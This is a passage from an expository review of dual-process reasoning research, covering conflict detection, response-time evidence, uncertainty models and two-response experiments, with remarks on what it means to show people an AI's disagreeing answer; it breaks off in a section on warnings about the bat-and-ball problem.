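# Whether disagreement makes people think again, and what that means for showing them an AI's answer

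## Fast and slow thinking, kinds of conflict, and how deliberation is measured

Psychologists who study reasoning distinguish answers that come to mind quickly and with little effort from answers that people work out slowly. Since the 1960s they have run many experiments on when people move from quick answers to slow reasoning, and much of the recent work suggests that people tend to do so when two answers conflict. This now matters in practice because AI systems offer answers to questions that people are also answering for themselves.

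A person might answer a question and then see a different answer from an AI appear beside theirs on the screen. The screen's designer hopes that the person will now think again.

A person who sees that an AI disagrees with them may reconsider their answer. They may also spend half a minute looking for reasons why the AI must be wrong, or switch to its answer without thinking. Half a minute of reconsideration and half a minute of self-justification look the same in a record of clicks and timings. So it helps to ask separately whether the person noticed the conflict, whether noticing it led them to deliberate, and whether deliberating improved their answer. Most measures of deliberation help answer only one of these questions.

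### Intuition and deliberation

An *intuition*, in this literature, is an answer that comes to mind quickly and with little effort. *Deliberation* is slow, effortful reasoning that draws on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, call the two Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Other writers call them System 1 and System 2, and the difference in terms matters little. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives examples of both. An educated adult knows at once what half of a hundred dollars is. To multiply 220 by 30, most people have to multiply 22 by 3, remember the 66 while they count the zeros, and then add the zeros back.

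Two problems come up often in this research. One is from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people feel drawn to 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

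The other is a base-rate problem, where the base rate is how common each group is to begin with. A study has 1,000 participants, of whom 995 are nurses and 5 are doctors. Paul is a participant picked at random. He is 34, owns a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? The description fits the stereotype of a doctor, and people given this problem strongly tend to answer "doctor". The base rate points to "nurse", because a random participant has a 99.5% chance of being a nurse before the description is considered.

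The description of Paul is also evidence. The odds start at 995 to 5, or 199 to 1, in favor of nurse, so his profile would have to be 199 times as common among doctors as among nurses before the two answers became equally likely. Researchers who score "nurse" as correct are assuming that the description is much weaker evidence than that, which seems fair when the details are a nice house and an interest in politics. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) say they use "correct" as shorthand for the answer that standard logic or probability theory prescribes, and they note that some people in the field question those norms.

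The base-rate problem also has a version with the numbers swapped. The study has 995 doctors and 5 nurses, so the description and the numbers both point to "doctor". Experimenters use no-conflict versions like this one as a baseline.

The definitions allow intuitions to be right and deliberation to be wrong. Someone who immediately answers that two and two make four, for example, is both intuitive and correct. People can use deliberation to defend their first answer (rationalization) or to replace it with another (override). Pennycook and colleagues include both in their three-stage model of what starts people thinking, but call override "decoupling".

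Researchers disagree about whether intuition and deliberation are two separate mechanisms. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between pairs of stocks, using predictions from four experts whose track records were displayed. They told one group to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took longer and chose better, as judged by a simple probability calculation. Yet the same computational model, in which all the evidence is weighed in parallel, fitted most people best in both groups, and the reflective group showed no shift towards step-by-step rules. Forst and Glöckner also think speed and effort are inadequate for defining intuition and deliberation, because the two do not reliably occur together. De Neys regards his account as compatible with either one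 mechanism or two. The dispute is probably not urgent for someone designing a screen, because people can think more or less carefully about an answer whichever side is right. But while it remains open, "deliberation" is best read as a description of how someone went about answering, with no claim about a separate part of the mind.

### What the word "conflict" covers

In the nurse-and-doctor problem, the conflict is internal, because the description brings one answer to the participant's mind and the numbers may bring another. Nobody tells participants that anything is wrong. The experimenter must infer whether a given participant has both intuitions, usually by comparing the problem with its no-conflict version.

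Disagreement is a difference between a person's answer and someone else's, and it doesn't require the person to have a second intuition. Someone who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents, and then sees an AI's answer of 5, may feel no inclination towards 5. De Neys discusses a related case. Your manager tells you that a new colleague named Sue is about to start, and an officemate later mentions that the colleague is a man. You are surprised, and you start to wonder whether you misheard the name or the officemate is mistaken. De Neys sets this example aside because, although outside feedback explains well enough why someone starts thinking, people often get none, so a theory of reasoning has to explain how they catch their own mistakes. His theory is therefore about people who reason unprompted, and an AI's answer on a screen is a prompt.

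Another kind of conflict is the hard choice, between options that a person values about equally. De Neys imagines two customers in a cafeteria that offers ice cream or a cupcake. John dislikes cupcakes and takes the ice cream at once. Steve likes both and has to think about it. Economists and psychologists who study choices about money and cooperation often mean this when they write about conflict. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argue in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* that it explains how long people take to decide whether to help others at a cost to themselves. People who chose a middle option took longer than those who chose either extreme.

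These differences matter when a finding about one kind of conflict is applied to another. An experiment showing that many people miss the conflict between Paul's description and the numbers would have little bearing on a screen that shows two different answers side by side, where anyone who reads both will notice the difference. People who slow down over an internal conflict may also slow down over an AI's answer, but assuming that they will is a more tempting mistake. In a disagreement, a person can copy the other answer or dismiss it because of where it came from, and neither is possible with an internal conflict.

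The laboratory problems are designed so that the tempting answer is wrong, and anyone who gives it up for the main alternative improves. An AI that disagrees with a person may be right or wrong, so giving up the first answer only sometimes helps. In the cupcake example, Steve can't become more accurate however long he thinks.

A conflict between a person's answer and one they are shown can become a conflict between their own intuitions. Seeing "5 cents" might remind them that the bat has to cost a whole dollar more than the ball, giving them a second intuition. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments on disagreement, because experiments on people reasoning alone cannot settle it.

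### What response times can show

Response time is the most common evidence of deliberation. Deliberation takes time by definition, but other things take time too, so a slow answer is not necessarily a deliberate one. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into the time needed to take in the question, reach a decision and make the movement that records it. An AI's answer on the screen adds reading time for anyone who looks at it, whether or not they reconsider anything.

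In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical experiment. An experimenter wants to know whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon, so she offers them a series of pairs and times their choices. If she stocks fine ales and cheap bourbons, most of the choices of ale will be easy, and therefore fast, and she will conclude that ale is the intuitive choice. A colleague with poor ales and good bourbons will conclude the opposite. In both cases, the response times reflect how much the drinks in each pair differed in appeal, not which kind of drink people intuitively favour.

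The same thing happens with real data. Krajbich and colleagues gave 25 people 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But these people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, so it was the easier choice for most of them, and its speed doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other, the type of choice no longer predicted the time. They could also create a difference in speed by selecting which trials to analyze. In a set of 216 choices between 25 dollars now and a larger sum later, impatient and patient choices took about equally long. When the researchers kept only 140 trials in which the immediate money was relatively attractive, impatient choices were a tenth of a second faster.

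In their third demonstration, 175 people decided how much of a stake of 40 units to pay into a common pot. The same people played two versions, which differed only in what each unit in the pot earned for every member of the group. When it earned 0.3 units, the faster half of the participants paid in less of their stake than the slower half (14% against 38%). When it earned 0.9, the faster half paid in more (70% against 58%).

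A simple model shows how this can come about with no change in the kind of thinking. In an evidence-accumulation model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the running total reaches a bound, at +a for the correct option or −a for the wrong one. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the correct option, and s is the size of the random noise. As Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, explain, the bound stands for caution: a higher one makes for slower and more accurate decisions. The drift is higher when the options are easier to tell apart. For a total that starts at zero, Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas that amount to these:

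mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The formula for mean time can be derived from the one for accuracy. If accuracy is p, the total finishes at +a in a share p of cases and at −a in the rest, so its average finishing point is a(2p − 1). The total moves at an average speed of v, so the mean time is a(2p − 1)/v. Substituting the formula for p gives the expression with tanh.

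With the noise s set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the results look like this:

| Situation | Bound a | Drift v | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Hard problem, same caution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% |
| No usable evidence, same caution | 1 | close to 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Easy problem, more caution | 1.85 | 2 | 0.92 | over 99.9% |

Lowering the drift from 2 to 0.5 nearly doubles the mean time and reduces accuracy by 25 percentage points, although the process is the same. At this level of caution, decisions are slowest on average when the person is choosing at chance. Raising the bound on an easy problem also gives a mean time of 0.92, but with hardly any errors, because the person waits for more evidence. So a designer who knows only that people took twice as long after seeing the AI's answer cannot tell whether they became more careful or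 just less sure.

This undermines less of the research on reasoning than it might seem. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a reply to Krajbich and colleagues, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that nobody should label an answer intuitive just because it came quickly. They call this mistake the labeling fallacy and add that many dual-process theorists had already condemned it. They defend comparing response times between two versions of the same problem. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, 81% of answers to problems like the one about Paul followed the stereotype, and participants took about 5 seconds longer to give such an answer when the numbers conflicted with the stereotype than when they agreed with it. The answers being compared are of the same type in both versions, so their type cannot explain the delay.

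Pennycook and colleagues concede in the reply that an accumulation model can also produce that delay, but they think a finer pattern is harder for such a model to explain. When the numbers are 700 against 300 instead of 995 against 5, the delay shrinks for answers that follow the stereotype, while answers that follow the numbers take as long as before. This supports their case but doesn't settle the question. The comparison does show that the conflict had some effect on people who still gave the stereotyped answer, but not what they did with the 5 seconds. In their 2015 paper, Pennycook and colleagues thought these people probably spent the time justifying the stereotype, or at least weighing it against the numbers.

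Response times can't show the order of people's thoughts either. Correct answers to problems of this kind have often taken longer, and the traditional explanation is that people think "doctor" first and then correct themselves. But Bago and De Neys point out that someone who worked from the numbers from the start, and never considered "doctor", could be just as slow. The link between time and accuracy is also unreliable. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on the Cognitive Reflection Test and found only a weak correlation.

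*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of the method, repeats a warning that the faster of two kinds of answer may still be slow enough to be deliberate. The selfish choices that Krajbich and colleagues timed took nearly 3 seconds, which is long enough for some thought.

### Asking people, hurrying them and letting them answer twice

Researchers also ask people how sure they are of their answers. If people are less confident on the conflict version of a problem than on the matching version without the conflict, they registered something about the conflict, even if they gave the tempting answer. De Neys reports that most studies find such a drop, though a few do not. Confidence is thus mainly a measure of noticing, but it is also related to how much people rethink. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*,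 40 participants rated how right their first answer felt and then had a chance to reconsider. The less right it felt, the longer they spent rethinking (the average correlation within a person was −0.44). Answers that they later changed had an average initial rating of 3.86, compared with 5.35 for answers that they kept. These results don't show whether the doubt caused the rethinking or whether harder problems caused both.

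A more direct method is to have people think aloud, or say afterwards what went through their minds. If a participant mentions the 995 nurses, that is good evidence that the number played some part. Not mentioning it is much weaker evidence that it played none, since people may use information without being able to report it. Verbal reports are especially poor evidence of the order in which thoughts occurred. Frederick wrote that people who solved his problems had often considered the wrong answer first, citing "introspection, verbal reports, and scribbles in the margin". Bago and De Neys note that he gave no figures, and they doubt that people have much insight into which of their thoughts came first. Asking for reasons can also change the reasoning. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) had some participants write a sentence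 of explanation with each answer, and those participants' scores rose slightly.

That experiment is also the best guide to what happens when researchers try to prevent or force deliberation. Isler and Yilmaz assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions and gave them five questions, including bat-and-ball. People under no constraint got 2.2 right on average. A limit of 5 seconds per question lowered this to 1.5. Participants who had to memorize a pattern of dots before each question and recognize it afterwards, a task meant to occupy working memory, averaged 1.9. Drops like these are evidence that a process requiring time or working memory had been helping people answer correctly.

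Answers given under a time limit are not a clean measure of intuition. Only 30% of answers met the 5-second limit, and the median answer took 7 seconds. Time limits also produced more answers that were neither correct nor the tempting wrong answer, such as that the ball costs 9 pence, and these seem to come from haste rather than intuition.

Making people wait did not improve their answers. Participants who could not submit an answer for 20 seconds took a median of 139 seconds over the five questions, against 93 in the group that received no task or instruction beforehand, but they scored about the same as people without constraints. Perhaps they did not use the extra time to think, or perhaps thinking did not help. An instruction to rely on reason did not raise scores either. This is slightly at odds with the result of Forst and Glöckner, whose participants chose better when told to reflect.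 The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Forst and Glöckner's participants could see four experts' predictions and gain from checking them again, whereas a person who is happy with an answer of 10 cents sees no reason to check it.

The two-response procedure combines these methods. Participants answer once under pressure, then see the same problem again and answer with as much time as they like. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used a typical arrangement for base-rate problems. Participants had 3 seconds to give their first answer while keeping a pattern of four dots in mind. Pre-testing had shown that 3 seconds was about enough to read the problem, move the mouse and click. Because the procedure records an early and a late answer from the same person, researchers can see whether the answer changed and in which direction, which they can't learn from timing single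 answers.

The method's weak point is the first answer, because no one can be sure that it involved no deliberation. Bago and De Neys ran four experiments, one with only an instruction to be quick, one with a deadline, one with a memory task and one with both, and the results hardly varied. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* describes two studies with stricter limits, in which the deadline went from 6 seconds to 5.5 and the memory task grew from four crosses to five. But De Neys admits that no fixed number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation, so a sceptic can always reply that the deadline was too generous. The first answer is best treated as the one that involved less deliberation.

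A gain on the second answer also needs careful interpretation. In the standard two-response condition that Isler and Yilmaz ran, scores rose from 1.6 on the first answers to 2.1 on the second, but people who answered only once, with no time limit, scored 2.2. The second look therefore mostly made up for the time pressure on the first answer.

The same caution applies when a screen takes a person's answer, shows the AI's and then allows a revision, because that is a two-response procedure with advice in the middle. Some people would revise on a second look whatever the screen displayed. To isolate the effect of disagreement, an experimenter needs a group that gets the second look without any AI answer, and preferably another whose AI agrees with them. The group with the agreeing AI serves the same purpose as the no-conflict twin.

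## What happens when two intuitions point to different answers

People accept most of their first answers and reconsider only a few. Researchers who study reasoning have had surprising trouble explaining what makes people reconsider those few, even when nobody points out a mistake.

### The self-triggering problem

On the traditional view, people answer intuitively by default and start deliberating when their intuition conflicts with the answer deliberation would give. Suppose someone reads about Paul, who was picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors, and thinks "doctor". On this view, they should start deliberating because the deliberate answer is "nurse". But they can't know that the two answers differ until they have worked out "nurse", so they would already have to be deliberating before the conflict could prompt them to start.

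De Neys considers several ways around this and finds fault with each. One is that people constantly deliberate with little effort, checking their intuitions and deliberating harder when needed. But if this light deliberation is enough to produce "nurse", the harder kind is unnecessary, and if it isn't, there is nothing to compare "doctor" with. Adding a third system to make the comparison doesn't help, because that system would also need the deliberate answer first. Another possibility is that people deliberate about everything from the start, in parallel with their intuitions. That would waste effort on all the questions that intuition gets right, and nobody could trust a quick answer until the slow one arrived. Pennycook and colleagues add that in parallel models, noticing a conflict still depends on deliberation, so the explanation is still circular.

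The hypothesis that people never switch to deliberation by themselves accounts for those who answer "doctor" and move on, but not for those who arrive at "nurse" without prompting.

Unlike all these proposals, hybrid models don't assume that people can reach "nurse" only by deliberating. If the number 995 can bring "nurse" to mind without effort, just as the description brings "doctor", a person can have both answers before deliberating, and the clash between them can start the deliberation. De Neys thinks such intuitions come mostly from practice. For example, a child who first works out 3 times 10 by adding will eventually just know that it is 30. De Neys admits that there is little direct evidence that the intuitions in these reasoning problems arose this way.

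### Three stages from intuition to answer

The hybrid model of Pennycook and colleagues has three stages. In the first, the problem brings one or more intuitions to mind, some faster and more easily than others. In the second, the person may detect a conflict between these intuitions. If so, they move to the third stage and deliberate in earnest, either rationalizing the fastest intuition or overriding it. Otherwise, they give the fastest intuition as their answer after a cursory check.

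In Paul's case, the description usually brings "doctor" to mind first. Someone who skims the numbers may have no second intuition, so there is no conflict to detect. Someone else may have a sense of "nurse" that arrives too late or too weakly to register as a conflict. A third person notices the conflict, reflects that few nurses own beautiful homes in posh suburbs, and gives that as a reason for answering "doctor". All three answer "doctor", but only the third has deliberated at any length.

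People can also override an intuition in more than one way. They may suppress "doctor" and settle on "nurse" because 995 of the 1,000 people in the group are nurses. Or they may combine both intuitions into a new answer. If they guess that the description is 20 times as common among doctors as among nurses, the odds that Paul is a nurse fall from 199 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and they conclude that there is about a 91% chance he is a nurse.

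The model thus allows that some people give the stereotyped answer because they miss the conflict, while others notice it but fail to override their first intuition. Researchers have often treated these two explanations as rivals. The model gives little detail about how strong a conflict has to be before anyone acts on it.

### Uncertainty as the switch

De Neys tries to fill that gap. In his working model each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which can grow, peak and decay. The closer two intuitions are in strength, the more uncertain the person is:

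U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths and U is the uncertainty. The person tracks U without effort. When it rises above a threshold they start deliberating, and when it falls below the threshold they stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 (De Neys gives no value). If "doctor" has a strength of 0.9 and "nurse" 0.3, U is 0.4, and the person answers "doctor" without deliberating, though perhaps with a slight doubt. If "nurse" instead has a strength of 0.7, U is 0.8 and the person starts to deliberate. They might find reasons to reject "nurse" until its strength falls to 0.4, which lowers U to 0.5 and ends deliberation. Or they might look for a good reason to say "doctor" and find none, so that its strength falls to 0.75. That raises U to 0.95, and they keep thinking. In this model, people stop when one answer is much stronger than the other, whether or not it is right.

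De Neys points out that, under the formula, two very weak intuitions of equal strength produce as much uncertainty as two very strong ones, although a conflict between weak intuitions hardly seems worth the effort. He suggests that multiplying U by both strengths might fix this. The table shows the results of each version.

| Intuitions | Strengths | U, basic formula | U, multiplied by both strengths |
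|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly ahead | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Close together | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Equal and strong | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Equal and weak | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Only one, fairly weak | 0.3 and 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The revised formula handles the weak pair but conflicts with De Neys's own account in the last two rows. He holds that people deliberate when a problem brings to mind nothing, or only a feeble hunch, but the revised formula predicts that they would feel no uncertainty in either case. He offers the revision as speculation, so this conflict doesn't refute the model, but it shows how much is still unresolved. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025) complain that explanations of this kind for base-rate neglect remain largely verbal and underspecified.

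In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Ackerman and Morsanyi raise another objection. They argue that if people deliberate for as long as their uncertainty stays above the threshold, someone who can't resolve a conflict would never stop thinking. Real people give up, say that they don't know, or ask for help. They prefer a model in which people demand less confidence the longer they have been thinking, and also limit how much time they will spend. De Neys had suggested that people lose interest in a problem they can't solve, but he did not include this in the formula. Ackerman and Morsanyi also list many influences on how long people think that the formula omits, including instructions, time pressure, relevant knowledge and anxiety.

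Braem and colleagues accept that people monitor uncertainty but doubt that uncertainty switches on a different kind of thinking. It may just make people more cautious, so that they gather more evidence before answering. In the accumulation model of the previous section, that would mean raising the bound. Ainslie sees a continuum of speeds with no natural break between fast and slow. Baron thinks a single switch from fast to slow thinking is not enough to describe how people decide. Someone buying a house, for example, spends weeks repeatedly searching, drawing conclusions and deciding whether to keep searching. He adds that some people dislike uncertainty and get rid of it by looking only for support for their first idea.

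Of these objections, the one about stopping seems the most damaging to the model as written. The objections from Braem and colleagues and from Ainslie mostly concern what deliberation is. The hybrid answer to the self-triggering problem still works even if they are right, because competing intuitions could make a person more cautious as easily as they could switch on a second system.

### Signs that people notice the conflict

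The hybrid answer works only if people have the second intuition even when they give the stereotyped answer. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that De Neys and Glumicic published in 2008, which found the delay of about 5 seconds described earlier. Participants also looked back at the numbers more often on conflict problems and remembered them better afterwards, yet they did not mention the numbers when thinking aloud. De Neys and Glumicic concluded that, at least for these problems, "heuristic thinking seems to be always accompanied by successful analytic monitoring".

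A brain-imaging study by De Neys and colleagues, also from 2008, is consistent with this. The anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with detecting conflict, was more active on conflict problems whichever answer people gave. A region of the right lateral prefrontal cortex associated with holding back a response was more active only when people chose the answer the numbers supported. So people who gave the stereotyped answer may have registered the conflict without suppressing the stereotype.

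The findings on looking back and better memory are useful because they don't depend on response times, which have several possible causes. But all these comparisons are with a version of the problem in which the numbers support the stereotype, so some of the difference in time could arise because agreement makes people faster. Either way, the numbers had an effect, so people hadn't ignored them, but the difference in time may overstate how much the conflict slowed anyone down.

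### Signs that they sometimes miss it

Later experiments showed that "always" was too strong. De Neys and Glumicic had used groups with very uneven splits, such as 995 to 5. In *Are we good at detecting conflict during reasoning?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012) varied the split over five experiments with Canadian students. In the first three, the students read a list of personality traits and judged which of two university subjects the person was studying. The last two used De Neys and Glumicic's own problems. The table shows how many seconds longer people took on conflict problems than on no-conflict ones.

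| Base rates | Participants | Extra time, stereotyped answer | Extra time, answer following the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated, left to general knowledge | 52 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Moderate, about 70 to 30 | 52 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Extreme, such as 995 to 5 | 32 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Extreme, De Neys and Glumicic's problems | 32 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Moderate, the same problems | 40 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

People who followed the numbers slowed down in every experiment, but people who gave the stereotyped answer slowed down reliably only when the numbers were extreme. The extra 0.5 and 0.7 seconds could still be real effects that the experiments had too few participants to establish.

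That seems to be what happened, because a more sensitive task later picked up an effect. In their 2015 paper, Pennycook and colleagues replaced the long description with a single trait. A participant might learn that a person from a group of nannies and politicians was "kind", then see how many of each the group contained, and choose which the person was. Each student in the first experiment answered 132 such problems, usually in about a second. In the second experiment, when the trait and the numbers conflicted, people who gave the stereotyped answer took 0.60 seconds longer if the numbers were extreme and 0.12 seconds longer if they were moderate, both statistically reliable delays. Answers that followed the numbers were delayed by about 0.7 seconds in both cases. Pennycook and colleagues take this as evidence that noticing a conflict and overriding an intuition are separate steps, since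 making the numbers more extreme affected only the noticing.

Averages like these can hide people who didn't notice the conflict. In the first experiment, 10 of the 58 people whose times could be compared (17%) were no slower to give the stereotyped answer on a conflict problem than to answer a no-conflict problem. They followed the numbers on only 5.8% of the conflict problems, compared with 48.7% for everyone else. They gave a plainly wrong answer about as often when the numbers and the trait agreed (5.4%), so the numbers seem to have had no influence on them. Another 14 people slowed by no more than a tenth of a second. In the second experiment, the share who didn't slow at all was 18% with extreme numbers and 29% with moderate ones.

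These figures are rough. Jonathan Evans, another reasoning researcher, pointed out to Pennycook and colleagues that someone with a strong leaning towards stereotypes may just give their favorite answer quickly. Some students may also have decided to ignore the numbers after a few dozen similar problems, which is different from failing to notice a conflict. But confidence ratings gave similar results. In a study by Mevel and colleagues that the 2015 paper cites, participants chose between two trays of marbles, and 44% were no less confident in their biased answers to conflict problems than in their answers to matching problems without conflict. Ferreira, Mata and colleagues (2016), in *Analytic and heuristic processes in the detection and resolution of conflict*, also point out that people who give biased answers have often misrepresented the premises, so the problem as they understand it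 contains no conflict.

How easily people notice the conflict also depends on what they have just seen. In the third experiment of the 2015 paper, extreme numbers slowed stereotyped answers by 0.57 seconds in students who had seen moderate numbers first, but by only 0.20 seconds in students who saw the extreme ones first. The fourth experiment changed the order within each problem and found that people gave more weight to whatever came just before the decision. Answers followed extreme numbers 58% of the time when the numbers came last and 37% when they came first. For moderate numbers, the shares were 46% and 18%.

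### Making the conflict stronger

Most of this research compares problems that contain a conflict with problems that don't. A sharper test of the hybrid models is to vary how close the two intuitions are in strength and see whether people deliberate more when the gap is smaller.

*Rise and fall of conflicting intuitions during reasoning* (2017) describes an early attempt to change the strength of each intuition by varying the order of information in a two-response experiment. The order had opposite effects on the first and final answers, which the researchers had not expected. They explained this by proposing that intuitions rise and decay over time, which De Neys later built into his model. The explanation may be right, but they came up with it after seeing the result, so the experiment doesn't test it.

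The preprint *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* reports a more direct attempt, in which 263 participants each completed six conditions in varying orders. The researchers added conflict within the descriptions. Some descriptions suggested one group, and others suggested both, as if Paul had some traits typical of a doctor and some typical of a nurse. The researchers also varied which of the suggested groups the numbers supported. As conflict increased, people neglected the numbers less in their probability judgments, were less confident, and took longer.

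The researchers manipulated the conflict and every participant saw every condition, so the results are good evidence that conflict caused the changes. It is less clear whether the changes amount to deliberation. The drop in confidence shows that people registered the conflict, but they could do that without deliberating. The extra time is consistent with deliberation, but in the accumulation model, mixed evidence alone would also make people take longer.

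People could have used the numbers more without deliberating, although this result looks like the strongest evidence that they deliberated. A description that fits doctors and nurses equally well is almost no help in telling which one Paul is, so it leaves the odds at 199 to 1 instead of cutting them to about 10 to 1, as in the earlier example. Someone who quickly weighed both cues, without any extra deliberation, would therefore rely more on the numbers when the description was mixed. Together, the three results match what the hybrid models predict and rule out the view that people never react to conflict on their own. Researchers could test whether the extra time goes into deliberation by repeating the experiment while participants hold a pattern of dots in memory. If conflict still increased the use of the numbers by as much as before, deliberation probably wasn't responsible.

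### The feeling of rightness

Conflict may not be the only thing that starts deliberation. In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook reported the two-response experiments that began a separate line of work. They proposed that every first answer comes with a feeling of how right it is, and that people keep the answer when the feeling is strong and think again when it is weak. Ackerman and Morsanyi report that in later studies this feeling predicted how much people deliberated, as in the experiment described earlier, where people spent longer rethinking answers that felt less right.

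The feeling that an answer is right seems to come partly from fluency, the ease with which the answer comes to mind. The answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem probably feels right to so many people because it comes so easily. The feeling can also reflect things that have little to do with whether the answer is correct, such as how believable a conclusion sounds or whether the person thinks the subject is beyond them.

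This account also avoids the self-triggering problem. De Neys's argument only works if the signal to deliberate is a conflict with the answer that deliberation would give. But people can feel doubt without having that answer, even as an intuition. A person can be uneasy about "10 cents" just because they read the question quickly, and start checking without any inkling of "5 cents". Such a signal would often be wrong, so people would miss many errors and double-check many correct answers, and they do both. Correct intuitions are therefore not the only solution to the puzzle.

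The two accounts differ most clearly when only one answer comes to mind. In the three-stage model, there is no conflict to detect, so nothing in the problem itself prompts much thought. If the feeling of rightness is the trigger, an answer that comes slowly and feels uncertain should prompt thought even with no competing answer. De Neys's formula makes the same prediction, because a single weak intuition leaves U high. He also suggests combining his account with work on the feeling of rightness. Pennycook and colleagues left the feeling out of their model only because their data had no bearing on it.

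When two answers do come to mind, the accounts may describe the same process, in which conflict weakens the feeling of rightness and the weaker feeling leads to more thought. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* supports the first step, finding that people solving base-rate problems were slower and less confident when intuitions conflicted, whichever answer they gave. On current evidence, it seems best to treat the feeling of rightness as the broader trigger and conflict between intuitions as one of the things that weaken it.

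### Whether correct answers need deliberation

If "nurse" and "5 cents" can be intuitions, some people should get these problems right immediately. In two-response experiments, many do. According to De Neys, people whose final answer is correct have typically given the same answer at the first stage. He adds that limiting deliberation reduces accuracy fairly little. In one of the largest studies, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, such limits lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% over a wide range of classic problems.

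Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found the same thing outside logic and probability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although Noah took them. The researchers gave people trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word, such as a question about the glass slipper Snow White left at the ball. Over three experiments, some people spotted the error at the first, hurried stage. Those who missed it were still less confident than on undistorted questions. Both effects tended to depend on how closely related the wrong word was to the right one.

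Training may give people more correct intuitions. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) used the two-response procedure in four studies to test whether a short explanation of a problem's logic helps people correct their first answers or improves the first answers themselves. The training favoured logical intuitions over stereotyped ones.

However, even a hurried first answer may involve some deliberation, as noted earlier. *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* reports that getting people to deliberate about the numbers can make them rely on the numbers more. People who get a problem right at the first stage often struggle to explain why, and explain it better after deliberating. Some researchers therefore suspect that the intuition responds to surface features that happen to go along with the logical answer. On two-option problems like Paul's, a hurried guess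 will be right half the time, but guessing can't be the whole explanation, because people also produce "5 cents" at the first stage.

Ferreira and colleagues question the habit of sorting answers into intuitive and deliberate ones at all, since most answers probably owe something to both. They had 70 students choose between a tray of 10 jelly beans and a tray of 100, where drawing a red bean would win money. If the trays hold 1 red bean in 10 and 9 in 100, the small tray offers the better chance but the large one has more red beans. With 11 in 100, the large tray is ahead on both counts. Let C be the probability that controlled reasoning decides the choice, and H the probability that the larger number of red beans decides it when reasoning does not. Then:

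P(large tray, no conflict) = C + H(1 − C)

P(large tray, conflict) = H(1 − C)

Subtracting the second from the first gives C, and H follows. When students had to choose as "most people" would, they took the large tray on about 89% of no-conflict trials and 27.5% of conflict trials, which puts C at roughly 0.62 and H at 0.72. When they were told to choose as completely logical people would, C changed but H did not. Response speed also affected C but not H. This suggests that some of what leads people to the better tray is under their control and takes time. But a correct intuition would also count towards C, so the method can't measure how much of C is deliberation.

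The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Neys accepts that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong first answer, and argues only that this is rare. How rare it seems depends on which people one counts. Suppose 30 people in 100 answer correctly at once and 10 more do so after deliberating. Three quarters of the correct final answers were then intuitive, which supports De Neys. But deliberation also raised the number of correct answers by a third, although 60 of the 70 people who started with a wrong answer still ended with one.

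## Why people who notice an error often keep their answer

When someone reasoning alone keeps a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether they missed the error or noticed it and kept the answer anyway. An experimenter can separate the two by telling people their answer is wrong, since anyone who reads and believes the message then knows about the error. If people kept wrong answers only because they missed the error, nearly everyone who believed the message would fix their answer.

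Many people who notice an error in their answer don't change it. Much of the evidence comes from *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), in which Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick report 59 studies with 72,310 participants. The studies mainly use the bat-and-ball problem from Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test.

### Warnings, hints and the answer itself

In *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), Meyer and Frederick first tested warnings, in five studies. In a control group, 13% of people answered correctly, compared with 23% of those who read "Be careful! Many people miss this problem". The effects of other warnings ranged from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17.

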